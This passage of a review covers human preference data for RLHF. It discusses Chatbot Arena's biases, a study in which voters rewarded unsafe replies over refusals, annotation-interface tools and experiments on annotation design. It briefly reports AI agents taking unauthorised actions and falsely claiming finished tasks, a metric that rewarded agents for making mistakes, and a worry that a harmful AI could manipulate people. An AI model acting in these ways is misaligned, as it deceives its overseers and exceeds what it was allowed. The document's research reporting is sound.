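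Singh and colleagues also disagreed with Arena about who benefits from the voters' unpaid work. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9%. Singh and colleagues had counted another 29.7% for models whose weights are public but which are not fully open source, and adding this group brings their figure to 38.6%, close to Arena's. Arena also said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

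Access to the data may be a large advantage. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that the result is weak evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI model judges the answers. The researchers partly answer this by citing a 98.6% correlation between the test and the Arena ranking.

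The researchers disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the site. Arena said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and were open to every company, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

The researchers wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Arena chose a milder remedy: since September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the model's release. The same month, it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. Like CrowdTruth's filter, this may exclude people who merely have unusual tastes.

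### Votes against refusals

Companies and researchers also train reward models on Arena votes, so it matters what the voters reward. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find out without guessing in advance. They applied it to seven datasets of human preferences, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The method has four steps:

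1. A program turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one reply's list from the other's.
2. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair.
3. A language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description on 300 other pairs.
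4. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning, after accounting for length.

On Arena, replies that refused a request were 31 percentage points less likely to win, the largest effect the researchers found. Headings, lists and bold text made a reply 19 points more likely to win, even with length held constant. In the comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had usually been right to refuse a harmful request and the other had often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe reply.

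The researchers then trained one reward model on the original votes and others on versions in which they reversed some of the votes where the refusal feature was strongest. The model trained on the original votes picked the safe reply on 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, compared with 46.2% for the model trained with 1,000 votes reversed. Random guessing would get 25%. Reversing the 1,000 votes did not measurably change accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions.

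That is a large gain from a small change, and it reaches the third level of the ladder. The improved model was still wrong on more than half of the safety questions, and Movva and colleagues did not use it to train a chatbot. Reversing votes also replaces the voters' judgement with the researchers'. This is reasonable if the votes are meant to teach a model the company's safety rules, but not if they are meant to show what the public wants.

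Applying the same reversal also changed the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Some models had therefore been losing votes for refusing harmful requests.

In Anthropic's 2022 dataset, by contrast, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 14 points. The wording of the task probably accounts for some of the difference, because Anthropic asked some of its annotators specifically about harm, while Arena lets visitors decide what makes a reply better. But the people, requests and models also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the wording. It suggests, however, that mixing the two datasets, as developers often do, can train a reward model on contradictory preferences.

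Feedback also depends on which replies people are shown. Participants in PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, got the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differed mostly in style and in whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's replies came from one model told to vary its values, and they differed more in content. Community Alignment's annotators disagreed most about layout. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

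### Arena in late 2026

Arena still publishes a ranking based on votes, and new models appear on it within days of release. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology news site, lists the standings for 16 to 22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, ahead of two other Gemini 4 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1,503. By Arena's formula, this 24-point lead means Gemini 4 Carbon would win only about 53% of votes against Claude Fable 5.2. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other. IT之家 notes that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences and is not an absolute test of ability.

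Since March 2026 Arena has also gathered votes by turning 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats on its site into contests, in which the user suddenly sees two replies, much like ChatGPT's two-reply prompt. These chats bring in longer and harder questions, but Arena found two new biases in the votes. People favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. If the site places models at random, the first bias adds noise but helps no company in particular. The second can help a company whose models are already popular in ordinary chats. Arena added both biases to its formula in May 2026, as it had done with length.

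Votes on single replies are less useful for evaluating AI agents, which may take dozens of steps to finish a task. In June 2026 Arena launched a separate ranking for agents, based largely on what happens during the work, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file, expresses disapproval or asks the agent to try again. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

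These signals do not require the user to press a rating button, but someone still has to decide what they mean. Arena's first measure of "steerability" counted how often an agent fixed a mistake immediately after the user corrected it. An agent therefore had to make mistakes to score at all, and making more of them gave it more chances to score. In September 2026 Arena began to score every turn that it could judge, including those where the user had nothing to correct.

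## Labelling tools built by HCI and visualization researchers

Arena corrects for length, layout and position after people have voted. Since 2022, several other groups, mostly in HCI and visualization, have built tools that try to improve the judgement itself by changing what annotators see and can do before they answer. These tools were at first mainly for judging simulated robots and later for judging text.

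Shi offers a way to sort these tools. His reference model, which he adapted from older models of information visualization, divides the path from an AI system to a recorded judgement into five stages:

1. Data sampling: the program chooses which outputs to show.
2. Visual transformation: it turns them into something easier to take in, such as a chart or a list.
3. Interactive display: the screen links that picture to the original outputs.
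4. Analysis and interaction: the annotator explores and compares.
5. Feedback: she answers, and the program converts her answer into training data.

An ordinary screen with two chatbot replies side by side skips the stages of transformation and interactive display.

### Ranking groups instead of pairs

An annotator who compares clips two at a time never sees the full range of a robot's behaviour. *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) presents CLRVis, a tool that lets her judge many moments at once. It draws a scatter plot in which each point is a moment from the robot's recent behaviour and similar moments lie close together. She hovers over a point to see a picture of the robot, then draws a loop around a cluster of points that look about equally good. After marking several clusters, she types their ranking into a box.

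The program treats every moment in a higher-ranked cluster as better than every moment in a lower-ranked one. With M clusters of S moments each, one ranking yields

M(M − 1)/2 × S²

comparisons, so four clusters of 20 moments give 2,400. Many of these carry nearly the same information, and Zhang and colleagues did not expect a speed-up anywhere near that size.

In their tests, the tool matched the performance of pairwise comparisons in less human time. A simulated arm needed 1,330 seconds instead of 3,345 (about 2.5 times faster), and a simulated cheetah that had to stand on its head needed 1,800 seconds instead of 12,489 (about 7 times faster). But most of this human time was simulated. The researchers assumed that a pairwise comparison takes three seconds, and they timed a few real rankings to estimate the rest. A real person taught the arm and one other robot in a handful of runs, with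 similar or better results. The pairwise method also used single images, which Christiano's team had found less efficient than clips.

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the idea to video clips and replaced the scatter plot with a ring. Segments on the inside of the ring are single clips, and segments further out are groups of similar clips, so the annotator can select a group with one click. Grey lines across the middle mark suggested comparisons on which the reward models' predictions differ, and coloured lines mark comparisons she has already made. The two groups she selects appear side by side, and she can remove a clip or move it to the other group before choosing which group is closer to the behaviour she wants.

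They also changed how groups become training data. A group of five clips and a group of eight form 40 possible pairs, but their program uses only eight of them, enough for every clip to appear at least once. When they used all the pairs, as CLRVis does, the robots often settled into mediocre behaviour and stopped improving.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried both this tool and an ordinary pairwise screen. They taught Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, to move to the right, and spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each tool:

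| | Pairwise screen | Group comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average true reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |
| Sessions in which it produced the better robot | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim that the difference between the robots is statistically significant. If the tools were equally good, the new one would win at least seven of ten sessions about 17% of the time. Participants also recorded 86.7% more preferences with group comparison, but that figure overstates the tool's advantage because one judgement about two groups counts as several preferences. Even so, the researchers both collected feedback from real people and measured what the trained system did, a combination missing from most interface research.

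In a larger test with simulated judges on six tasks, group comparison with free exploration raised the average reward by 69% over pairwise comparison. However, the simulated explorer chose its groups using the robots' true rewards, which a person cannot see. When the researchers allowed each method the same number of preferences, the advantage of group comparison with exploration over pairwise comparison was smaller and could have been due to chance. Group comparison without exploration then did worse than pairwise comparison. Its benefit had come from producing more preferences, while exploration also made each preference more useful.

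Most of the ten experts found group comparison more efficient but harder to use, and the one whose robot scored highest called it "more cognitively demanding". The researchers recommend showing fewer than 200 behaviours at a time and doubt that the ring would scale to language models. An annotator can watch several robots hop at once but has to read chatbot replies one at a time.

### Pointing out details in robot videos

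For *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) began by asking 12 people to compare videos of a robot arm moving cans from one table to another. The participants had trouble settling on criteria, missed details such as a can brushing the table, and got bored. One of them at first penalised the robot for knocking a can over because he assumed that it could not pick the can up afterwards. After he saw a video in which it did, collisions mattered less to him, so his earlier answers reflected a standard he no longer held.

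Their tool keeps the two videos side by side and adds four kinds of help:

- Buttons jump to key moments, such as a collision or the release of the can.
- A chart shows the feature on which each video is most unusual, such as the length of the arm's path, and where it falls among all the videos.
- The program shows very different videos first, so that people see the range before they face close calls.
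- After every ten or so new pairs, it repeats an old one, then praises the annotator if her answer matches or suggests a break if it doesn't.

The researchers randomly assigned 42 participants to FARPLS or a plain two-video screen. Each participant judged 105 different pairs of videos and ten repeats. FARPLS users gave the same answer on 89% of the repeats, compared with 79% for the others. FARPLS users took 39% longer, about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12, but found the work less boring and no more mentally demanding.

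Annotators can be consistent without being accurate, though. If a chart keeps drawing attention to the length of the arm's path, an annotator may start to choose short paths every time, even if she doesn't care about path length. Only the FARPLS group received messages about their consistency, so the tool coached them on what the study measured. Because they got all four kinds of help together, the results don't show which kinds worked. The study also didn't measure what a robot would learn from people's answers.

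The design also depends on a simulator that recorded the position of every object, which let the program find collisions and measure paths. A chatbot's reply has no comparable record, so someone would first have to decide which features of the text matter.

### More ways to answer

Cluster ranking, group comparison and FARPLS all end in a preference. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-Blender*, changed the feedback stage by putting five kinds of answer on one screen:

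| Kind of feedback | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Rating | Moves a slider for one episode of behaviour |
| Comparison | Drags several episodes into order |
| Correction | Picks the moment at which the agent went wrong and chooses a better action |
| Demonstration | Controls the agent herself |
| Description | Brushes over the part of the picture that matters |

In one example, an agent in a simple grid world makes an unnecessary turn. Someone comparing episodes can only mark the whole episode as worse than another, while someone correcting the agent can point to the turn. The program converts every answer into a common format for training a reward model.

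RLHF-Blender is an instrument for experiments more than a finished labelling tool. Researchers can switch any of its features on or off, and if they leave only the ranking of two episodes, they have the 2017 set-up with video clips. One experiment that Metz and colleagues proposed would measure how reliable each kind of feedback is, using a version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

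The parameter β measures how closely people's answers follow their real preferences. If someone's real preferences put one option a point ahead of another, they choose it 88% of the time with a β of 2, but only 62% of the time with a β of 0.5. Most researchers assume a value for β, but Metz and colleagues wanted to estimate it from human studies, with separate contributions from the kind of feedback, the task, the stage of training and the person. If a screen helped people judge, the estimated β would then be higher. They had not yet fully evaluated their system when they described it in 2023.

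RLHF-Blender sorted feedback along six dimensions, such as whether it concerns one step or a whole episode, and whether the person judges what the agent did or shows what it should have done. For their later framework, Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers, expanded the list to nine dimensions and added seven measures of quality. They developed the framework because people want to express a lot, but an algorithm needs input in a form it can learn from. A choice between two options is easy to learn from but conveys little information. The owner of a household robot who wants her cups in a particular cupboard, for example, can easily show the robot where they go, but would find it tedious to compare pairs of videos until it learned this.

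Some robotics researchers now build more detailed labelling interfaces for their own experiments. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators watch two videos of a robot and mark which is better on each of several criteria, or that they are equal. For some tasks, such as putting toast on a plate, annotators first type in their own criteria. The labels can then show that the robot was faster but clumsier in one video, which a single overall choice would not record.

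### Highlighted words and linked claims

Designers of text-labelling tools have had to account for the effort of reading. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, interviewed annotators at Google about the screen they used to judge summaries, and redesigned it to address their complaints. The new screen was easier to read and let annotators click a word to highlight it throughout the article and the summaries, for instance to see which summaries mentioned a particular person.

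Six in-house annotators, all with at least six months' experience, judged 500 articles on each screen, with three judgements per article. Average agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), fell from 0.59 on the old screen to 0.46 on the new one. It recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the drop. But the researchers had also changed the task from picking the best of five summaries to ranking as many of the best as annotators liked, so the pilot cannot show whether the highlighting helped or harmed.

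The study by Gooding and colleagues shows why researchers should watch what annotators do as well as ask for their opinions. All the annotators said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it, while another highlighted 509 words. Gooding and colleagues suspect that some praised the tool because they felt their jobs might depend on it. The interface also recorded how often annotators changed their first choice, which was significantly related to how much they agreed with one another. A laboratory could use these changes to find difficult comparisons without asking annotators to rate their confidence.

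*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) goes further and changes the text itself. The annotator first sees two ordinary replies. Pressing a "decompose" button moves them to the sides of the screen and shows two lists of short claims between them. GPT-4 writes the claims by splitting each sentence into single pieces of information. For example, a sentence about an actor who has also written and directed two short films and is developing a feature becomes four claims. Claims less relevant to the question appear in paler grey. Lines labelled with keywords connect similar claims in the two replies, and hovering over a claim highlights the claims linked to it and the original passage.

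The researchers recruited 160 people online, and each judged five comparisons on a plain screen and five with DxHF:

| | Plain screen | DxHF |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the reference label | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| Average time per comparison | | 18 seconds longer |

The gain of 4.7 points, or about one more matching answer in every 21, is statistically significant. The gain was 6.4 points among the 138 participants who were less than fully certain of their answers. This fits the tool's purpose, since someone who already knows which reply they prefer has little use for a list of claims. However, participants rated their certainty after using each screen, so the screens may have affected who counted as unsure.

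The main difficulty with the DxHF study is its reference labels. Shi and colleagues took them from Anthropic's 2022 dataset and called them ground truth, but each is an annotator's choice made in a plainer interface, and Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with such choices. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with an earlier annotator. If the list of claims helped a participant notice an error that the annotator had missed, her answer counted as wrong.

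This could make the tool look worse or better than it is. Suppose the older labels are right 75% of the time and the two groups make their mistakes independently. A participant who is right with probability p then matches the older label with probability

0.75 × p + 0.25 × (1 − p)

Matching rates of 61.6% and 66.3% would imply that participants were right 73% of the time on the plain screen and 83% with DxHF, so the real gain would be twice the measured one. But if both groups are impressed by the same confident, mistaken reply, a higher matching rate could mean more shared mistakes. An independent check of which reply was better would show whether accuracy had improved.

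All 160 participants also worked from the same ten conversations, so the result may depend on those ten. The researchers excluded short replies, pairs of very different lengths and questions that needed specialist knowledge. In a follow-up, 36 people tried DxHF with and without its main features. Their answers matched 66.7% of the time with the full tool, 65.7% without the links and 63.0% without the grey shading. With 108 answers per version, the two reduced versions differ from the full tool by one answer and four answers, too few to show which feature matters.

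The extra time DxHF takes looks reasonable when the alternative is to ask more people. If three participants using the plain screen had voted, and their errors were independent, their majority would have matched the reference about 67% of the time. That is hardly better than one person using DxHF, and it requires two more people to read both replies. But laboratories usually collect one label per pair, and 18 extra seconds on each of 100,000 comparisons adds up to 500 hours of work.

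Using a language model to guide how people read also carries a risk. DxHF gives no verdict, which makes it safer than the kinds of rater assistance that misled DeepMind's fact-checkers. But it shows claims that a program has rated less relevant in pale grey, and a reply's error can be in one of those claims. To limit this risk, Shi and colleagues kept the original text available and the claims in their original order. They also acknowledge that the tool suits factual comparisons, not judgements of tone or coherence. One participant warned that people may analyse the claims and never read the text as a whole.

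### A comparison tool that Google adopted

Google did adopt a comparison tool on a large scale, but its users were model developers. When developers train a new version of a model, they often have another AI model compare its replies with an older version's on hundreds or thousands of prompts. The result is a single figure, such as a 56% win rate, which does not show why one version did better. For *LLM Comparator*, Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024) spoke to more than 20 people at Google about this work and found them scrolling through long replies in spreadsheets.

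LLM Comparator puts the replies in a table, with the words they share in green, next to charts that help to answer three questions:

- When is the new model better? A chart breaks the win rate down by type of prompt, such as coding or writing emails.
- Why did the AI rater prefer it? The program groups the rater's stated reasons under headings such as "is more concise" and counts them for each model.
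- How do the replies differ? The program lists phrases that one model uses far more often. In the researchers' example, "Here's an example" appears 150 times in one model's replies and three times in the other's.

Within three months of being announced inside the company, the tool had more than 400 users, who had analysed over 1,000 comparisons with it. Large teams built it into their evaluation systems, so a link to it appears when an evaluation finishes.

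In a study with six of these developers, some used the tool to check the AI rater. One hid the column of scores and, acting as a human annotator, tried to predict them from the replies. Another read the low-scoring replies closely because the rater is not always right.

Kahng and colleagues did not test whether the tool led to better models, so its adoption is not evidence that it did. The tool spread because its users could choose to open it, it saved them work they disliked, and its designers, who worked at the same company, revised it in response to complaints. To adopt DxHF, by contrast, a training team would have to agree to pay for slower work by annotators, and it could see the resulting improvement only after training another model.

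### Between two research communities

The papers on cluster ranking, group comparison, FARPLS and DxHF do not report any AI laboratory using these tools to collect training data. RLHF-Blender's developers had not yet deployed it in a realistic setting when they described it. Shi, who co-authored the papers on group comparison and DxHF, uses both as the case studies for his reference model but mentions no laboratory that uses either. Google's highlighting screen was an update to an internal company tool, but the pilot study does not report that Google trained a model on the results.

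The alignment community has noticed some of this work. *Data quality for alignment*, a page in an online map of alignment research, includes DxHF in its list of results and estimates that the equivalent of 20 to 50 people work full-time to improve data for alignment.

Shi says that AI researchers treat the interface as an implementation detail, which is a fair description of their papers. Gooding and colleagues had already made the same complaint in 2023 about the summarization and chat projects at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose papers show the screens but hardly explain them. The laboratories designed those screens with some care, as the written interpretations in OpenAI's summarization project show, but they did not test them against other designs. Those screens include InstructGPT's ranking page, which is Shi's own example of an interface that mattered.

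HCI and machine-learning researchers publish in different places, so each group can easily miss the other's work. FARPLS and DxHF appeared at conferences on user interfaces, and group comparison appeared in a computer graphics journal. RLHF-Blender appeared at a machine-learning conference, but only as a workshop paper. HCI reviewers can accept a tool because people give more consistent answers with it, but a training team wants to know how the tool affects the model, which studies with a few dozen participants and a robot simulator rarely show.

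In a 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who works on visualization, wrote that she expects machine-learning researchers to manage the design of comparison tasks without HCI, and that psychophysics or decision science may have more relevant advice. She thinks HCI has more to offer on the larger question of what people need from a model and how their values differ. She compares the HCI researcher to a statistician who is hired to analyse a client's data and replies that the client should have collected different data. Such advice can be valuable, but few clients want to hear it, and machine-learning researchers have little incentive to slow down for it.

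One reader replied that alignment researchers worry more about a system that has a harmful goal and is clever enough to manipulate people, a danger that no screen design obviously addresses. Hullman answered that HCI covers much more than the final screen, though she agreed that it would not solve many technical problems. She advised HCI researchers to learn machine learning well enough to publish in its venues, because people who want to change a field have to understand it first.

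### Training language models on designers' sketches

In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) at Apple carried an interface study through to trained language models, as Hullman recommends. They wanted a model to write better-looking web pages. Earlier projects had asked designers to rate or rank pages according to written guidelines, but the designers disagreed so much that the data were noisy. The team suspected that the form of the question partly caused this, since a designer often had to choose between two pages with different faults and could not say how to fix either.

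They built four screens and had 21 professional designers use them:

- Ranking: choose the better of two pages or, if both are poor, the better starting point.
- Commenting: type a list of criticisms and suggestions.
- Sketching: mark the faults on a picture of the page.
- Revising: edit the page directly in design software.

The last three correspond to things designers already do at work. A language model had written 32 versions of each page, and a program had removed the obviously bad ones so that designers could focus on subtler faults. The researchers turned each response into a preference pair. For example, they paired a revised page with the original and treated the revision as better. They collected about 1,500 annotations and used them to train several models.

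Judges then compared pages from the resulting models. Training on sketches and revisions improved the models significantly more than training on rankings, and the best model beat every other model in the test, including the larger GPT-5. People also agreed more often about the pairs from comments, sketches and revisions than about those from rankings.

This is evidence at the fourth level of the ladder, and it concerns language models instead of simulated robots, but it does not isolate the effect of the display. A designer who ranks two pages can only choose between designs the model has already produced, while one who revises a page adds a better design to the training data. An edited page also has at least one fewer fault than the original, so it is not surprising that people agree about which is better. The study therefore supports asking for a different kind of answer, as Metz and colleagues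 recommend and as OpenAI's summarization team had suggested in 2019. It provides less evidence about tools like DxHF, which change only how the question is displayed.

A similar test of DxHF would mean training one chatbot on labels from the plain screen and another on labels from the linked claims, then having people compare the two. The existing data cover only ten conversations, which are far too few to train a reward model even though 160 people judged them. Wu and colleagues had far fewer participants but spread their work over many pages, which gave them enough variety to train on.

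## Experiments that vary the question, the scale or the screen

Designers of labelling tools often change several features at once, which makes it hard to tell which changes helped. Other researchers have kept the items the same and changed one part of the interface, such as the order of two questions, the form of the answer or the wording above the buttons. Most of these experiments are small, and some use AI models in place of people, but they give the most direct evidence of whether the interface affects the data.

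### Annotation as a survey

Survey researchers have studied this problem for decades. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites their finding that people answer differently depending on whether a survey asks if the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. Wording affects answers about opinions more than answers about facts. Respondents also save effort by picking an answer that is good enough without weighing all the options, and some give false answers to make the survey shorter.

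A preference comparison is usually an opinion question, and annotators answer many of them in a row for pay, so the same effects are likely. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) describe RLHF as a mixture of survey research and content moderation. They argue that it falls short of survey standards in defining what a question measures, whom the annotators represent and how to combine the answers. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, Lambert warns engineers that preferences depend on context and framing, and drift during and after labelling. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical framework that treats labels as measurements and separates sources of variation such as the item, the annotator and the situation.

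Collecting more answers tends to cancel out random measurement errors, but not systematic ones, which push the answers in one direction.

### Five ways to ask about a tweet

Kern's group asked whether each of 3,000 tweets contained offensive language and whether it contained hate speech. They recruited 917 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task. Everyone read the same definitions and examples and judged up to 50 tweets. Three people judged each tweet in each version.

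| Version | Labels of "offensive" | Labels of "hate speech" |
|---|---|---|
| A: both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: hate speech for all the tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: offensive language for all the tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

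Version D produced a quarter more hate speech labels than version A, from the same tweets and definitions. Version A produced the fewest labels of both kinds, perhaps because people can leave a box unticked without considering it. Kern and colleagues suspect this design is also the most common in practice, since it takes the fewest clicks. In versions D and E, people found more of whichever kind they looked for first. The researchers suggest annotators may have been tired by the time they reached the second batch.

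To see whether these differences carried over to a trained system, the researchers used each version's labels to train BERT, an early language model, to classify tweets. They trained it on 2,250 of the tweets and tested it on the other 750, using the test labels from all five versions. For offensive language, balanced accuracy averaged over ten training runs ranged from 77.2% when BERT was trained on version A's labels to 80.2% with version C's. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. Guessing would score 50%.

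The five classifiers also disagreed about individual tweets. Krippendorff's alpha between their predictions, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech. Part of this disagreement would have arisen even if every annotator had used the same screen, because each version had different annotators and two groups would not have given identical labels.

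The accuracy figures do not show that version C is the best design. Nobody knows the right answer for these tweets, so a high score means only that a classifier agreed with the combined labels of all five groups of annotators. Four of those groups answered the two questions separately, which may have put version A's classifier at a disadvantage. Surprisingly, classifiers did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from the others. If people had learned a different idea of hate speech from each screen, each classifier should have done best on its own version's labels. The screens may instead have changed how readily people said yes, or how carefully they read.

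This evidence reaches the fourth level of the ladder because the classifier is the finished system. But sorting tweets is closer to what a reward model does than to what a chatbot does.

### The same tweets, labelled by AI

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tested whether such effects also occur in AI annotators, which do not get tired. They gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4. They asked the two questions separately or together (in either order), showed one tweet or six at a time, and did or did not ask for a confidence score. Each model ran three times with each of the 12 resulting designs.

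Repeated runs of the same model with the same design produced mostly the same labels, with a median kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement). Changing the design between runs lowered the median to 0.76. Showing six tweets at a time lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. Asking for confidence scores raised the share labelled offensive by 2.3 points and lowered the share labelled hate speech by 1 point.

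The effects also varied between models. Showing tweets in groups of six led three models to label more of them as hate speech and the other four to label fewer, so a correction designed for one model could make another's labels worse. Across combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

Reiter and colleagues compared this with the human experiment. The standard deviation between designs was about 5.7 points for the AI annotators and 2.7 to 3.3 points for the people. The comparison is not quite fair, because nobody tested people with groups of six tweets or a request for confidence scores. But it shows that a laboratory cannot avoid questions about interface design by replacing its annotators with a model. Repeating a task is also a poor test of its design, because repetition reveals only random error and a systematic effect of the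 design will be the same every time.

### Scores against choices

OpenAI dropped 1-to-10 ratings in 2019 after early trials, and most laboratories now collect comparisons. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested how much the choice between ratings and comparisons matters. (This is Hritik Bansal, not the Bansal who studied overreliance on AI advice.) The test used 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers scored the replies one at a time from 1 to 7, and another 13 saw them in pairs and picked the better one or "equal". The researchers combined three people's answers for each item and converted the scores into choices, so that a reply scored 5 beat one scored 4.

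| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same verdict | 40.6% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

The researchers emphasise that the two formats disagreed on almost 60% of pairs, but most of those disagreements involved a tie. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. In one case, people choosing between replies liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people scoring replies separately marked the dense one down for not following the instructions.

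Different people used the two formats, so some of the disagreement is between people. The researchers also checked how often a fourth person's choice matched the verdict of the first three, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". The result was 62.7%. By the same method, the two formats agreed with each other

40.6% + (45.0% / 2) = 63.1%

of the time. So the formats agreed about as well as people using the same format did. The match is not exact, since three people's combined verdict should be steadier than one person's, but it suggests that much of the 60% is ordinary disagreement.

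An AI annotator allows a cleaner test because the same annotator can use both formats. GPT-3.5's choices between two replies contradicted its own scores on 58% of 42,000 pairs, but the two formats picked opposite winners on only 8.9%. In the other contradictions, one format produced a tie. Many of the ties arose because the researchers recorded "equal" whenever GPT-3.5's choice changed with the order of the replies.

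Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices. Instead of training a chatbot, they used a shortcut called best-of-n. Alpaca wrote 64 replies to each of 553 new requests, and the reward model picked the reply it scored highest. People then compared the selected replies with those of an older OpenAI model, again in both formats. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate:

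| How people judged the results | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing between replies | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By scoring replies separately | +5.0 | +4.3 |

A laboratory would conclude that choices make much better training data than scores if it evaluated its models by asking people to choose between outputs, but it would see hardly any difference if it asked them for scores. Comparisons may therefore look good partly because researchers usually use comparisons to evaluate the trained models too.

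The experiment does not settle which format is better for training, because GPT-3.5 provided nearly twice as many choices as scores and the two reward models used different training formulas. All the training labels also came from an AI model, so the results provide little evidence about how scales and buttons affect people.

### Coins or the goal

Knox and Stone, who developed TAMER, later examined what people mean when they prefer one clip to another. The usual answer, which Christiano's team built into its reward model in 2017, is that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, called the partial return. An alternative is that people prefer the clip with better decisions. Researchers measure this by regret, which is how much the moves in the clip reduce the best score still possible.

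*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a small driving game. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50 and ends the game. Suppose the goal is five moves away, so the best possible score is 45. One clip shows the car spending three moves on a detour that collects two coins and leaves it eight moves from the goal, with no coins left to collect. The other shows the car making three moves straight towards the goal.

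| | Detour for coins | Straight towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best score still available afterwards | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Regret | 45 − (−1 + 42) = 4 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, partial return predicts that 88% of people will choose the detour, while regret predicts that 98% will choose the direct route. If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, it will learn a reward function that treats driving towards the goal as rewarding in itself. Earlier work by members of the group had found that regret describes people's choices better, but partial return is simpler to use and most existing methods assume it.

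Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change people's answers to suit the algorithm. They taught everyone the rules of the game to keep their goals the same, and varied how people expressed their preferences. In one experiment, the screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret. In another, people learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised choosing by it. In the third, only the question changed. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

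The researchers measured whether people's choices moved towards the intended rule, and whether a reward function learned from those choices led to near-perfect play more often than the control group's did:

| Change | Intended rule | Choices moved towards it | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | Yes | Better |
| | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Teaching the rule | Partial return | Yes | Worse |
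| | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | Partial return | Yes | Better |
| | Regret | No | Better |
| Changing the question | Partial return | Slightly | Better |
| | Regret | Slightly, possibly by chance | Better |

Displaying the quantity worked well, but it requires knowing the true reward, which RLHF is supposed to discover. The researchers present it as a proof of concept. Teaching is practical, but people who learned to choose by partial return did so, and their choices produced a worse reward function than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of partial return, which makes some rewards impossible to determine from people's choices. Learning to calculate regret and then a second game seems to have exhausted people, who reported more trouble concentrating than the partial return group did.

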